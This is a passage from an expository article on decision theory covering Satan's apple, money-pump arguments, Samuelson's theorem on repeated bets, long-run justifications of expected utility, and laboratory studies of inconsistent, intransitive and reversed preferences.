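Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes. If she takes finitely many, nothing happens to her. If she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden. Either way she eats what she has taken. She cares most about staying in the Garden, and after that about eating as much apple as possible.

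Satan points out that she should take the first piece whatever else she does. If she takes finitely many others, one more is harmless. If she takes infinitely many others, she will have to leave anyway and might as well have more apple. The same argument applies to every other piece, so she takes them all.

Suppose first that Eve has to decide about all the pieces at once. Satan's reasoning would be sound if there were finitely many of them. For example, someone's green trousers might look better than their other trousers with any combination of shirt and shoes. If they have finitely many outfits, at least one is best, and it must include the green trousers, since otherwise switching to them would improve it. But Eve has no best selection, because one more piece would improve any finite selection and infinitely many would be a disaster. She can therefore reject Satan's argument and take a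 million pieces, even though a million and one would have been better.

Eve's problem is harder if she decides about one piece at a time. Gustafsson's proof works because refusing one of the dean's raises ends the series, so a candidate who expects to accept every later raise has a reason to stop now. But refusing a piece of apple doesn't stop Satan from offering the next one. If Eve expects to take infinitely many later pieces whatever she does now, she has a reason to take this one too.

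The dean could use this to make money from a candidate who cares only about money. He offers $10, then $5, then $2.50, and so on, with a fine of $40 for accepting infinitely many of these payments. Each payment is worth taking, whatever the candidate does about the others. But the payments total $20, so a candidate who takes them all loses $20 after the fine, when refusing them all would have lost nothing. The dean never needs more than $20 to make the offers, so an endless series of them doesn't require an endless supply of money.

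### Binding oneself

If Eve can bind herself at the start to take exactly a million pieces, she keeps the Garden. Arntzenius and colleagues think a mere intention would not be enough, because after a million pieces she would still have just as good a reason to take another. They accept that if she can't bind herself, and believes that her present choice doesn't affect her later ones, rationality requires her to take every piece and lose the Garden.

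They think Eve suffers because she can't bind herself, not because she is irrational. They try to make this easier to accept by replacing her with infinitely many advisers, each of whom decides about one piece in a separate cubicle. Adviser 37 can't influence the others, so the best he can do for Eve is recommend piece 37. Every adviser reasons correctly, but their combined advice gets her expelled.

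The binding has to be nearly perfect. Suppose Eve binds herself to refuse every piece, but has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each one anyway. Over 1,000 pieces, the chance that she takes any is about one in 10,000. If the pieces never run out, she will take infinitely many with probability one.

Meacham (2010) argues in *Binding and Its Consequences* that this defence of Eve has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and that we should reject it. The defence seems to excuse too much, because the dean's candidate with circular preferences would also do better if they could bind themselves, and so could also blame their losses on being unable to.

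Agents like Eve are vulnerable to a money pump even though their preferences have no obvious defect. In *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014) conclude that if neither binding nor any other solution works, money-pump arguments are invalid.

A defender can answer by limiting the argument to finite series. If Satan had cut the apple into a billion pieces, Eve could have taken all of them and stayed in the Garden. The defender loses little by this, since three offers are enough to make a candidate with circular preferences pay. But the defender can no longer use the claim that the dean could go on forever as a reason to think the candidate irrational, because endless offers can also ruin people whose preferences are in perfect order.

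### Double or nothing

Many decisions involve chance, and repeating a favourable gamble can be ruinous too. Suppose the candidate can stake all their savings on a bet that doubles them with probability 0.51 and otherwise leaves nothing. Each round multiplies their expected savings by 1.02, so after n rounds they are 1.02ⁿ times the original amount. But the chance of having anything left is 0.51ⁿ. After ten rounds, these figures are about 1.22 and 0.0012. With $600 to start with, the results are:

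| Rounds | Expected savings | Chance of having anything left | Savings in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $612 | 51% | $1,200 |
| 10 | $731 | 0.12% | $614,400 |
| 100 | $4,347 | About 6 in 10³⁰ | About $7.6 × 10³² |

For any finite number of rounds, one more would raise expected savings by 2%, so no number of rounds is best, just as no number of pieces of apple is best. Never stopping leads to ruin with probability one, so its expected value is zero, even though the expected value of stopping after n rounds grows without limit as n increases. We therefore can't infer the expected value of playing ten rounds from that of playing forever, or vice versa.

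But a gambler doesn't need to live forever to be ruined. On average, it takes about two rounds. Whether it is reasonable to commit to ten rounds depends on what money is worth to the gambler. A gambler who maximizes expected utility will commit to ten only if having $614,400 instead of nothing is worth more than 840 times as much to them as having $600 instead of nothing. For a single round, $1,200 only has to be worth about 1.96 times as much as $600.

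Choosing a policy of always betting therefore involves different considerations from accepting one bet. But someone who would accept the bet at every level of wealth they might reach should also accept any fixed number of rounds, because each round raises their expected utility. For this person, the single choice and the policy conflict only when the rounds never end.

Pruss (2022), in *Expected utility maximization*, gives an example in which a loss doesn't end the game. On day n, someone can give up half a unit of utility for a one-in-2ⁿ chance of gaining 2ⁿ units. The expected gain is one unit, twice what they give up, so maximizing expected utility means accepting the gamble every day. But the chances of winning shrink so quickly that, with probability one, the person wins only finitely many times. After that they lose half a unit every day, and their losses eventually exceed everything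 they have won.

Pruss thinks this casts doubt on accepting such gambles even for a limited time. Suppose the game lasts 200 days and the player is choosing a policy for the last 100. Always playing has an expected gain of 50 units, but the chance of winning anything is less than one in 2¹⁰⁰, and without a win the player loses 50 units. Refusing seems sensible because the chance of winning is so small, but that chance is the same whether or not the game would have gone on forever. A defender of expected utility can accept that always playing is a bad policy for eternity and still recommend it for the 100 days.

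### Samuelson's theorem

In *Risk and Uncertainty*, Samuelson (1963) describes a bet he offered to colleagues over lunch. They could call a coin toss, winning $200 if they were right and losing $100 if wrong. One colleague refused because he would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain, but said he would accept 100 such bets.

The colleague reasoned, correctly, that over 100 tosses he was virtually sure to come out ahead. He needed only 34 correct calls to make a profit, the probability of getting at least that many was more than 99.9%, and his average profit would have been $5,000. Samuelson objected that the worst loss also grows, to $10,000, and that a person who maximizes expected utility has to consider the size of possible losses as well as their probability. He then proved that if someone would refuse a bet at every level of wealth they could reach during a series of such bets,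 they must refuse the whole series.

The proof starts with the last bet:

1. Suppose the person has agreed to n independent bets and has one left to play. Whatever has happened so far, their wealth is at a level where they would rather not bet.
2. The last bet therefore lowers their expected utility in every case, so n bets are worse than n − 1.
3. By the same reasoning, n − 1 bets are worse than n − 2, and so on down to one bet, which is worse than none.

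If W is the person's starting wealth, Sₙ the total result of n bets, u their utility and E the expected value, then E[u(W + Sₙ)] < E[u(W + Sₙ₋₁)] < … < u(W).

For example, suppose that someone's utility at a wealth of w dollars is −2^(−w/100). At any level of wealth, Samuelson's bet is as bad for them as losing about $17 for certain. A series of 100 bets is as bad as losing about $1,700, because the small chance of a very large loss outweighs the almost certain profit.

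Samuelson thought his colleague should have asked for smaller bets. The same person would be happy to bet $1 against $2, and 100 bets of that size would be worth about $49 to them. He made the same point about insurance. A company that insures twice as many ships has more to lose, and its owners become safer only if they also divide the risk among more people.

Samuelson also considered the rule of choosing whichever option is more likely to leave you better off, which would justify the colleague's answer but leads to circular preferences. Suppose option X gives a 51% chance of winning $1 and a 49% chance of losing $100, Y is to do nothing, and Z gives a 51% chance of losing $1 and a 49% chance of winning $100. The rule prefers X to Y and Y to Z. But if X and Z are independent, Z turns out better than X about 74% of the time, so the rule also prefers Z to X. The dean could therefore take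 money repeatedly from anyone who followed the rule to avoid Samuelson's theorem.

### Refusing at every level of wealth

The theorem also assumes that the decision never changes. Before the last of the 100 bets, the colleague could have lost as much as $9,900 or won as much as $19,800, and the theorem applies only if he would refuse another bet at both extremes and everywhere in between. Samuelson warned in a footnote that someone who would take the bet at a higher income might accept a long series.

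Suppose a person counts each dollar below their starting wealth as 2.5 times as important as each dollar above it. One bet gives them an even chance of gaining 200 units of utility or losing 250, so they refuse. Two bets give a one-in-four chance of gaining 400, a one-in-two chance of gaining 100, and a one-in-four chance of losing 500. The average is a gain of 25 units, so they accept. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because they refuse a single bet only near their starting wealth. After the first bet, they would be willing to take a second whether they had won or lost.

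This assumes that they keep comparing their wealth with the original amount. If they reset the dividing line to their current wealth after each toss, they would refuse every bet they considered separately but still accept two sold together. Samuelson's theorem wouldn't apply to them either, since their preferences over levels of wealth would change with every toss.

Ross (1999) shows in *Adding Risks* that accepting a long series of good bets can be consistent with expected utility. Whelan (2024) explains in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion* that Ross's conditions require a limit on how bad losses can be and no limit on how good gains can be.

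Whelan argues that more ordinary preferences support Samuelson's view. People usually become more willing to take a given risk as they get richer. Whelan proves that, for small bets, such people need more wealth to accept a longer series, and finds the same pattern in calculations with larger bets. If their utility is −1/w, where w is wealth, they will take one of Samuelson's bets when they have $401, but need $1,103 to take a series of eleven. Someone with $420 would take one bet but refuse a series of two. So a person may refuse a series without refusing the single bet at every level of wealth.

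Whelan also criticizes Samuelson's method of adding bets one by one, because having agreed to some bets changes how much risk a person can tolerate in the next. This criticism is fair when the method is used without Samuelson's premise, but it doesn't affect the theorem, which assumes that the person would refuse the next bet however the others had changed their wealth.

### The freedom to stop

A footnote specifies that Samuelson's colleague would have to play all 100 tosses and would learn the results only at the end. Being free to stop would make no difference to someone who satisfies Samuelson's premise, because they would stop before the first toss. But it can matter to someone whose willingness to bet depends on their wealth.

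The table shows the guaranteed amount of money that a person with $380 and a utility of −1/w would find as good as each offer.

| Offer | As good as having |
|---|---|
| No bet | $380.00 |
| One bet | $377.67 |
| Two bets, with no stopping | $363.50 |
| Up to two bets, stopping after a win | $360.78 |
| Up to two bets, stopping after a loss | $380.65 |

They refuse one bet, and they refuse two if they have to play both. But they accept if they can stop after losing the first, because a win takes them to $580, where another bet is attractive, and a loss takes them to $280, where they would rather not continue. If they had to stop after a win instead, they would bet again only after a loss, when they can least afford it.

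A commenter on Pruss's post cites a general result about the freedom to stop early, which Erol Peköz published in 2002. Under some mild conditions, people who have this freedom should accept a long enough series of good bets, and stopping when behind works better than stopping when ahead. The conditions must exclude anyone who would refuse the bet at every level of wealth, because being able to stop doesn't help someone who never wants to bet.

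The freedom to stop has a different effect in double or nothing. A single loss takes all the player's money, so the player can keep any only by stopping while ahead, and someone who cares only about expected money never has a reason to stop.

### What long-run averages can justify

Samuelson's colleague appealed to the law of averages, and so do some defenders of expected utility. By the law of large numbers, if someone repeats the same gamble independently, their average result will almost certainly approach the gamble's expected value. For example, a gambler's average loss per dollar staked approaches the casino's advantage. But *Long-Term Behavior of Casino Games* (2025) notes that it is inaccurate to treat a gambler's bets as identical and independent.

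The assumption is even less accurate outside casinos. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people choose a career or a spouse only a few times, and that the options are different each time. The results also aren't always independent. If one course of antibiotics fails, the next is more likely to fail too, because resistant bacteria may have spread. The argument also requires that a gain be worth the same regardless of what else a person has won, but $10 million from ten games of roulette isn't worth ten times as much as $1 million from one.

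Schwarz (2018), in *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility*, shows that the choices don't need to be identical. Suppose someone faces many different decisions, the results are independent, and no single decision matters vastly more than all the others. Suppose also that earlier choices don't determine which decisions come later. Then the person's total utility will probably be close to the sum of the expected utilities of the options they chose, so maximizing expected utility each time is likely to produce a high total. Double or nothing doesn't meet the last condition, because a player who loses once has nothing left to stake.

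This improved argument is about large finite numbers, so it suits people better than an argument about the limit. Schwarz observes that someone could choose the option with the lowest expected utility in their first 10¹⁰⁰ decisions, maximize expected utility from then on, and still have the same average in the limit as someone who always maximized, but no one would live long enough to reach the later decisions.

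The argument also has to be about totals, since people live on their total, not their average gain per decision. In the comments on Schwarz's post, Pruss points out that the total need not converge as the average does. If someone wins or loses $1 on each toss of a fair coin, then after 10,000 tosses their average result will typically be within a cent or so of zero and their total tens of dollars away from it.

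Pruss (2022) gives a more extreme case in another post. Gamble n pays 2ⁿ/n with probability one in 2ⁿ, and otherwise costs 1/(2n). Every gamble has a positive expected value. With probability one, the player wins only finitely often, and their average result and the average of the expected values both approach zero, so the law of large numbers holds. But the losses of 1/2, 1/4, 1/6, 1/8, ... add up without limit, so the player loses an infinite amount.

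Pruss uses such cases to pose a dilemma for Schwarz. A long-run argument seems to assume that it is irrational to follow a policy that will almost surely do worse in the end. If that assumption is true, maximizing expected utility is irrational in Pruss's cases. If it is false, doing better in the end is no reason to maximize expected utility in ordinary cases either. Schwarz replied that perhaps one shouldn't always maximize expected utility. One could also avoid the dilemma by dropping the endless future and claiming only that a policy is better if it is very likely to produce a higher total over the choices a person will actually face. That claim supports accepting 100 bets of $1 against $2 and implies nothing about an infinite series.

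The long run also matters to theories that allow more caution than expected utility does, such as the philosopher Lara Buchak's, which lets people give extra weight to an option's worse outcomes. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, argues that if rational people choose according to their attitudes to extended courses of action, Buchak's theory recommends roughly the same choices as expected utility. Over many small gambles, a bad total becomes so unlikely that giving it extra weight makes little difference.

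But this applies only to people who treat their choices as parts of one series, and only if that series is long enough. Someone with a single large decision left can't rely on other results to make up for a bad one. Even a casino, which takes thousands of bets a day at favourable odds, could be ruined by a run of bad luck, because, as Samuelson pointed out, a tiny probability is still not zero.

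## How people answer when the same choice is put to them again

All these arguments rely on the assumption that an agent who accepts an offer once will accept it again. But in laboratory experiments, many people who see the same two options again a few minutes later pick the other one, even though they have learned nothing new. How much this matters for the repetition assumption depends on why they switch.

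Most of the experiments are designed to keep winnings from building up from round to round. Subjects choose between lotteries dozens of times, and at the end the experimenter draws one choice at random and pays out only that one. Within a session, each repetition also concerns the same prize on the same day, so attaching dates to the options, as Davidson and colleagues did, can't explain a changed answer.

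### Fifteen menus, five times each

In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) studied 308 people at universities in St Andrews and Bonn. They built seven lotteries with prizes of up to 24 pounds or euros. One lottery had a 10% chance of paying nothing, a 60% chance of paying 10 and a 30% chance of paying 20. From these seven they made 15 menus of two, three or four lotteries.

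Everyone saw all the menus in the same order at the beginning and at the end, and three more times in random order in between, which made 75 decisions. Nobody saw any lottery results along the way. Subjects could also answer "I'm not choosing now", but if the final draw picked that decision, they had to choose then and pay a fee of 0.50. Each decision had a 1 in 75 chance of being drawn, so postponing cost less than a penny on average.

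For each round of 15 menus, Dohmen and Gerasimou counted how many people gave answers that all fitted a single ranking of the lotteries (ordinal utility), and how many of them gave answers that also fitted expected utility. A postponed choice counted as a failure.

| | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted ordinal utility | 34% | 57.5% |
| Fitted expected utility | 24% | 40% |
| Violated transitivity | 25% | 12% |
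| Chose a plainly worse lottery | 7% | 3% |
| Postponed at least one choice | 16% | 15% |
| Average time per decision | 20.7 seconds | 8.1 seconds |

People became more consistent without any feedback. The share whose choices fitted ordinal utility rose in every round and was still rising by about five percentage points at the end, so five rounds are too few to tell where it would level off.

People can choose consistently within each round but change their ranking between rounds. In each of the first two rounds, 81 people gave answers that fitted some ranking without ties, but only 42 of them had the same ranking both times. In the last two rounds, 141 people met that standard both times, and 99 of them kept the same ranking. Over all 75 decisions, 26% of the subjects fitted one ranking and 17% fitted expected utility. These percentages allow for ties, because Dohmen and Gerasimou treated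 all the lotteries a person ever picked from a menu as equally good choices from that menu. Only 34 people, or 11%, fitted one ranking and never picked different lotteries from the same menu.

Some of the improvement may have come from a shortcut. Someone who always took the lottery least likely to pay nothing would choose the same way every time from 13 of the 15 menus, without thinking much about what they like. But other evidence suggests that people came to trust their later answers more. When someone's choice from a pair had changed between the first and last rounds, Dohmen and Gerasimou asked them at the end which lottery they now preferred, without reminding them of either choice. In 71% of cases they named their last choice, and in 25.5% their first. If they had been switching between lotteries they liked equally, the two figures should have been closer, although a recent answer is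 also easier to remember.

Earlier, smaller experiments gave conflicting results on whether practice alone makes people's choices more rational. Dohmen and Gerasimou report that John Hey showed 53 people the same 100 pairs of lotteries in five sessions at least two days apart, and found no evidence that they became more rational. Gijs van de Kuilen and Peter Wakker found that choices moved towards expected utility over 15 rounds when people saw each chosen lottery played out, but not when they didn't. But Michael Birnbaum and Ulrich Schmidt found fewer violations of expected utility over four rounds without feedback.

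### Switching on purpose

Some people deliberately change their answer when a choice is repeated. Agranov and Ortoleva (2017), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, had 80 students in Los Angeles choose between pairs of lotteries. In one part, ten questions came up several times, separated by other questions, and nobody told the students to expect repeats. In a later part, seven of the questions came up three times in a row, and the students were told this in the instructions.

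Some of the questions were easy, but the hard ones had no obviously better option. One hard question was a choice between equal chances of 38, 38, 38 or 77 tokens and equal chances of 16, 16, 94 or 94 tokens, with each token worth five cents.

Of the students, 90% gave different answers to the same question at least once when the repeats were far apart, and 71% did when the repeats came in a row. Almost all the switching was on hard questions. When hard questions were repeated in a row, students took a median of seven seconds over the first answer and two seconds over the second and third, which is about as long as it takes to move the mouse. They are therefore unlikely to have weighed up the lotteries again and reached a new conclusion.

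Agranov and Ortoleva also asked the students to explain their choices. Of 52 who had switched answers when the same question was repeated in a row, 41 wrote that they had done so deliberately, six that they had changed their minds, and one that the options were equally good. None called it a mistake, and the most common reason given was that they wanted to spread their bets.

Only one choice would count, so students could not offset a loss on one lottery with a gain on another, which is the usual reason for spreading bets. A student who picked each lottery some of the time was choosing a lottery between lotteries. The expected utility of that mixture is a weighted average of the two lotteries' expected utilities, so it cannot be higher than the better one's. Someone who prefers the mixture must be confused or value lotteries in a way that violates expected utility.

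Agranov and Ortoleva favour the second explanation. In the theory they use, a person has several ways of valuing money and judges each option by the least favourable. In a simplified example, one way of valuing gives two lotteries scores of 10 and 4, and another gives them 4 and 10. Each lottery then counts as a 4, but tossing a coin between them averages 7 either way. Students who switched in the consecutive repeats were also somewhat more likely to violate expected utility in a separate test.

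What people later write about their motives is weak evidence, and telling them that a question will appear three times may make some think they should vary their answers. Stronger evidence is that 29% of the students paid a token at least once to have the computer toss a coin for them. Carelessness over small sums doesn't explain the switching, because half of 26 Caltech students switched when they answered one hard question three times in a row for prizes of up to $45. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) replicated the main finding in *Beyond Noise* and concluded that neither task difficulty nor mental load could explain it. In their data, people switched when prominent features of the lotteries conflicted, such as the chances of the most extreme outcomes.

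Someone who deliberately changes their answer when a choice is repeated may still have the same preferences and be following the same policy. For example, a person could follow the rule "vary the answer when there is no clear winner" all their life.

### Learning what one likes

In 1996, the economist Charles Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have stable preferences but have to discover them through experience. It predicts that people will change their answers often at first and less often as they learn.

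Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2018) point out in *Preference Discovery* that people can settle on the wrong answer. One of them avoided celeriac for years because she was sure she would dislike it, then tried it and liked it. Such mistakes can last because people who underrate a vegetable may never try it, whereas those who overrate it buy it and find out. Suppose a person guesses that a new food is worth 3 to them when it is really worth 8, and a familiar food at the same price is worth 5. They expect to lose 2 by trying the new food, which is worthwhile only if their guess might be wrong and they have enough meals ahead of them to benefit.

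In their model, people therefore eventually stop experimenting, and their choices become stable. The remaining errors are mostly about things they wrongly expect to dislike. Delaney and colleagues tested this online with fictitious goods whose true values they had set themselves, so they could tell when a subject was wrong. Losses from bad choices shrank over time but didn't disappear, so a person can give the same answer every time and still be mistaken about what they want.

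Plott's hypothesis fits the rise in consistency that Dohmen and Gerasimou found, but their subjects never experienced the results of their choices, so they could only have learned by thinking. They may have discovered a ranking they already had, or made one up as they went along. Agranov and Ortoleva argue that discovery can't explain their own results, because 71% of the students were still switching late in the experiment. That is good reason to think discovery isn't the whole explanation, but the same person could learn what they want on some questions and deliberately vary their answers on others.

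### Letting people decline to choose

Many experiments require an answer to every question, which can create inconsistencies. Suppose someone ranks A above B but has no idea how C compares with either. If they have to choose, they may guess. One time in four, the guesses will put B above C and C above A, and their recorded answers will form a circular ranking they never had.

Dohmen and Gerasimou cite three earlier studies in which people who could abstain chose more consistently than people who had to answer. In their own experiment, which had no forced-choice group for comparison, 192 of the 486 postponed choices were between the same two lotteries, and 20 people postponed that choice all five times. Both lotteries had a 62.5% chance of paying nothing and an average payout of 6. One offered a 15% chance of 10 and a 22.5% chance of 20, and the other a 20% chance of 9 and a 17.5% chance of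 24.

Someone who liked the two lotteries equally would have picked either and avoided the fee. Repeated postponement suggests that these people couldn't rank the lotteries, or didn't want to work through awkward percentages for a small prize. The share of people who postponed a choice hardly changed over the five rounds, so seeing the menus again didn't resolve the difficulty.

People who postpone choices may look more consistent merely because they give fewer answers that could conflict. Dohmen and Gerasimou guard against this by counting a violation of transitivity when someone picks x over y and y over z but postpones the choice between x and z. If they ignore postponed choices instead, the share of people whose last-round choices fitted a single ranking rises from 57.5% to 68.5%.

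### Explaining a changed answer

Each explanation of why people switch answers predicts a different result if the same choice kept coming up. The table includes a sixth possibility, that what the person wants really does vary from one occasion to the next.

| Explanation | With further repetition | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Occasional slips continue, perhaps fewer with practice | The person sometimes picks a plainly worse option and disowns the choice later |
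| Indifference | Switching continues until a small bonus breaks the tie | The person won't pay to mix or to postpone |
| Deliberate mixing | Switching continues, even between consecutive repeats | The person pays for a coin toss |
| Incomplete preferences | Switching continues if the person must answer, abstention if not | The person pays to postpone the same choice each time |
| Learning what one likes | Switching fades | The person stands by the later answer |
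| Changing wants | Switching continues as circumstances change | Answers given on the same occasion fit together |

Indifference is especially easy to confuse with other reasons for switching. In Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment, 80 people made choices that fitted one ranking throughout, but for 46 of them the ranking had to include ties. The method would also classify people who varied their answers on purpose as indifferent, as long as the apparent ties fitted a ranking. Donald Davidson and the economist Jacob Marschak warned in 1959 that treating every reversal as a tie would probably make indifference "all-pervasive". Agranov and Ortoleva add that exact ties should be rare, whereas between a third and a half of their students switched on any given hard question. Some of the 46 may therefore have been varying their answers on purpose.

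### Whether anyone chooses in a steady circle

The victim of a money pump has a circular ranking and answers the same way every time. None of the 308 people in Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment behaved like this. Some violated transitivity, but nobody consistently picked one lottery over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first. However, the lotteries weren't designed to produce circular choices.

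In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky used five gambles, ranging from *a*, with a 7 in 24 chance of $5, to *e*, with an 11 in 24 chance of $4. Each step added 1/24 to the chance of winning and took 25 cents off the prize. Cards showed the chances as black slices of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Tversky expected some people to choose between neighbours by the prize, and between distant gambles by the chance of winning. Their preferences would then be circular, for the same reason as those of a coffee drinker who can't taste one extra lump of sugar.

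Tversky screened 18 Harvard students and invited back the eight who leaned towards this pattern. In five weekly sessions they chose between the gambles in each pair 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make it harder to remember earlier answers. They could not say that they were indifferent. Tversky counted someone as preferring whichever gamble they chose more than half the time, and by this standard six of the eight had circular preferences. One student's choices were:

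| Pair | Choice | How often |
|---|---|---|
| *a* and *b* | *a* | 75% |
| *b* and *c* | *b* | 85% |
| *c* and *d* | *c* | 80% |
| *d* and *e* | *d* | 85% |
| *a* and *e* | *e* | 85% |

When Tversky explained transitivity to the students afterwards, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it. Because of the screening, these results show that circular choices can occur but not how common they are. In a short test with 36 other students, 13 fitted the pattern with the original gambles, but only 6 did when the steps in probability were larger and so easier to see.

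### Cycles or changing rankings

In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober object to Tversky's standard with the example of a student who lets his adviser choose where on campus to meet. She always picks the place closest to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. Her ranking is transitive on each day. Over all three days, however, she picks the alumni centre over the library two-thirds of the time, and she picks the library over the coffee shop and the coffee shop over the alumni centre just as often, so the totals form a circle.

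Changing rankings can't explain every pattern of choices, though. Suppose another adviser picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. Each preference is absent at most 10% of the time, so he holds both at least 80% of the time. If his ranking is always transitive, he must pick A over C at least 80% of the time. In general, if P(x, y) is the probability of choosing x over y, transitive rankings require that P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1.

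The student in the table broke this limit. He chose *a* over *c* 70% of the time and *c* over *e* 60% of the time, so he should have chosen *a* over *e* at least 30% of the time, or six times out of 20. He did so three times. But even if his true rate were 30%, he would choose *a* three times or fewer in about 11% of such sets of 20 choices, and the other two percentages are also estimates. Regenwetter and colleagues applied the test to 107 data sets from other studies, each pooled from many people. Twelve broke the limits, but only four did so by more than chance would easily explain. One would expect about four even if everyone's rankings were transitive.

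Regenwetter and colleagues also report a dispute about Tversky's statistics. In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed that his significance test didn't suit this kind of hypothesis. With a corrected test, only one of the violations of transitivity he reported was significant. In 2005, Jay Myung, George Karabatsos and Iverson compared several models by a different method, and the results favored Tversky's conclusion. Regenwetter and colleagues reply that the comparison left out models in which transitive rankings change over time.

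They are right that Tversky's totals don't prove that anyone had a circular ranking, but totals within the limits don't prove that no one did. A third adviser might always rank the three places in a circle but name the wrong one a third of the time. Her totals would match those of the adviser who picks the closest place. To tell them apart, the student would have to ask about all three pairs on the same day. The adviser who goes by distance would never give circular answers, but the mistaken one would on one day in three. Someone answering at random would give them on one day in four, so it would take many days to distinguish the mistaken adviser from a random one.

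Later work has found stronger signs of circular preferences by using options designed to produce them. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, used sets of three lotteries in which the first will probably pay more than the second, the second more than the third, and the third more than the first. Samuelson's example of a rule that leads to circular preferences works in the same way. They report that circles can be the most common pattern, even after allowing for transitive rankings combined with chance. The subject is still open, and Ranyard, Montgomery and Luckman (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, compare theories in which a better prize can make up for worse odds with theories in which it can't.

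### How much of the repetition assumption these experiments test

The experiments most directly test whether preferences stay fixed. Over about an hour, with the same menus and no new information, most people didn't act on one unchanging ranking. Such unsteady answers would slow a money pump without stopping it. If the choices of Tversky's student were independent of one another, he would accept five trades in a row round the circle only 37% of the time, and would complete ten circles without a refusal about once in 22,000 attempts. But a trader who could repeat each refused offer would need only about six offers per circle on average. The pump would work only if the student was willing to pay for the trades, which Tversky never asked him to do.

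The experiments also show that people are less likely to judge each offer alone when they know it will be repeated. Tversky mixed in other gambles so that his students would treat each repeat as a fresh choice, and afterwards they weren't sure whether any pair had come up twice. When Agranov and Ortoleva announced the repeats, many students treated the three questions as a set and divided their answers between the options. A dean who announces his offers in advance can't assume that people will answer each one as they would if it came alone.

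Letting subjects postpone a choice only slightly relaxes the requirement to answer every offer. Dohmen and Gerasimou's subjects still had to choose eventually if the draw picked a postponed decision, and nobody could collect their money and leave within the first hour. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about people who walk away.

They are even weaker evidence about offers that never end. Tversky's students saw each pair 20 times, and most other subjects saw each choice five times or fewer. Even 20 identical answers would not show that someone never changes. A person with a 1% chance of switching at each repeat would have an 82% chance of giving the same answer 20 times in a row, but less than a one in 20,000 chance of giving it a thousand times in a row.

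## Whether people lose money through repeated inconsistent trades

Tversky's students made circular choices between gambles, but nobody tried to take money from them by trading on those choices. Other experimenters have taken money from people by exploiting preference reversal, an inconsistency that is far more common in the laboratory than steadily circular choices. Most of those people stopped losing money within a few rounds.

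### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, used two typical bets. The safer bet gives an 81% chance of £4, and the long shot gives a 19% chance of £18. The two bets pay almost the same on average, £3.24 and £3.42. Many people choose the safer bet when they see the two side by side, but put a higher price on the long shot when they value each separately. Far fewer choose the long shot and put a higher price on the safer bet.

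The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported this pattern in 1971. Braga's review of later research, *Preference Reversal* (2003), reports that when their bets had real payoffs, 32% of answers showed the common reversal and 5% the opposite one. Slovic and Lichtenstein suggest in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* that people setting a price start from the prize and adjust it downwards for the odds, but not far enough. A long shot needs a large adjustment, so its price is too high. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott repeated the work in 1979, hoping to discredit it, and found the same pattern.

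A trader can exploit the reversal in three steps. Suppose someone prefers the safer bet but prices it at £3 and the long shot at £5.

1. The trader sells them the long shot for £5.
2. The trader swaps it for the safer bet, which they prefer.
3. The trader buys the safer bet back for £3.

They own neither bet, as at the start, and have lost £2.

This resembles the dean's pump, but it usually doesn't involve a circular ranking. In 1990, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested for circular rankings by setting a sum of money for each pair of bets and asking people to choose between that sum and each bet. In about half of the reversals, the sum fell between the person's two prices, as £4 would in this example. Braga reports that only 10% of these cases involved circular choices. In about two-thirds of them, people preferred the money to both bets, even though they had priced the long shot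 above that sum. Their choices consistently ranked the money first, the safer bet second and the long shot last. A trader could profit from these people only by switching between asking for prices and offering choices.

### Pumping people in the laboratory

In 1985, Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien tested a money pump on subjects who had not been warned about it. The subjects chose between the bets in six pairs and priced all twelve bets, knowing only that the experimenter could hold them to any trade their answers implied. For each pair in which a subject had chosen one bet but priced the other higher, the experimenter ran the pump once and took the loss from the subject's $7 stake. The subjects then answered all the questions again and went through the same trades. A comparison group answered the questions twice but was never pumped.

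| | Reversals per person, first run | Reversals per person, second run | Average size, first run | Average size, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pumped | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |
| Not pumped | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |

The size of a reversal is the gap between the two prices, which the trader collects. Multiplying the averages gives a loss of about $8 per person in the first run and $3 in the second.

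Braga concludes that people become less inconsistent after losing money through repeated inconsistent trades. The fall in reversals is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the group that lost money started with more reversals than the group that didn't, and ended with almost the same number. Reversals fell by 46% in the first group, but they also fell by 29% in the second, so some of the improvement probably came from practice.

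Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu used a harsher design in 1990. Each of their 83 subjects saw one pair of bets at a time, said which they preferred and named a fair price for each. If the answers conflicted, the experimenter led them through one cycle of trades that lost them money, then asked about the same pair again, repeating this until the answers agreed. On the first pair, 29 people gave conflicting answers, and they needed an average of 1.7 rounds to stop. The experimenter could continue for as long as it worked, as the dean can, but typically got only one or two rounds from each person, whereas the dean gets ten.

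These subjects could learn to avoid losses unusually easily. Nobody ever played the bets, so their answers could only lose them money. They could have protected themselves by naming the same price for both bets, without deciding what either was worth to them. The experiment shows that people quickly learn to give safe answers, but not that their preferences changed.

### Whether the lesson carried over

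Chu and Chu's subjects applied what they had learned to new bets. Of the 40 people who had lost money on at least one earlier pair of bets, only one reversed their preference again on the third pair. Six of the 43 who had not yet lost any money reversed theirs.

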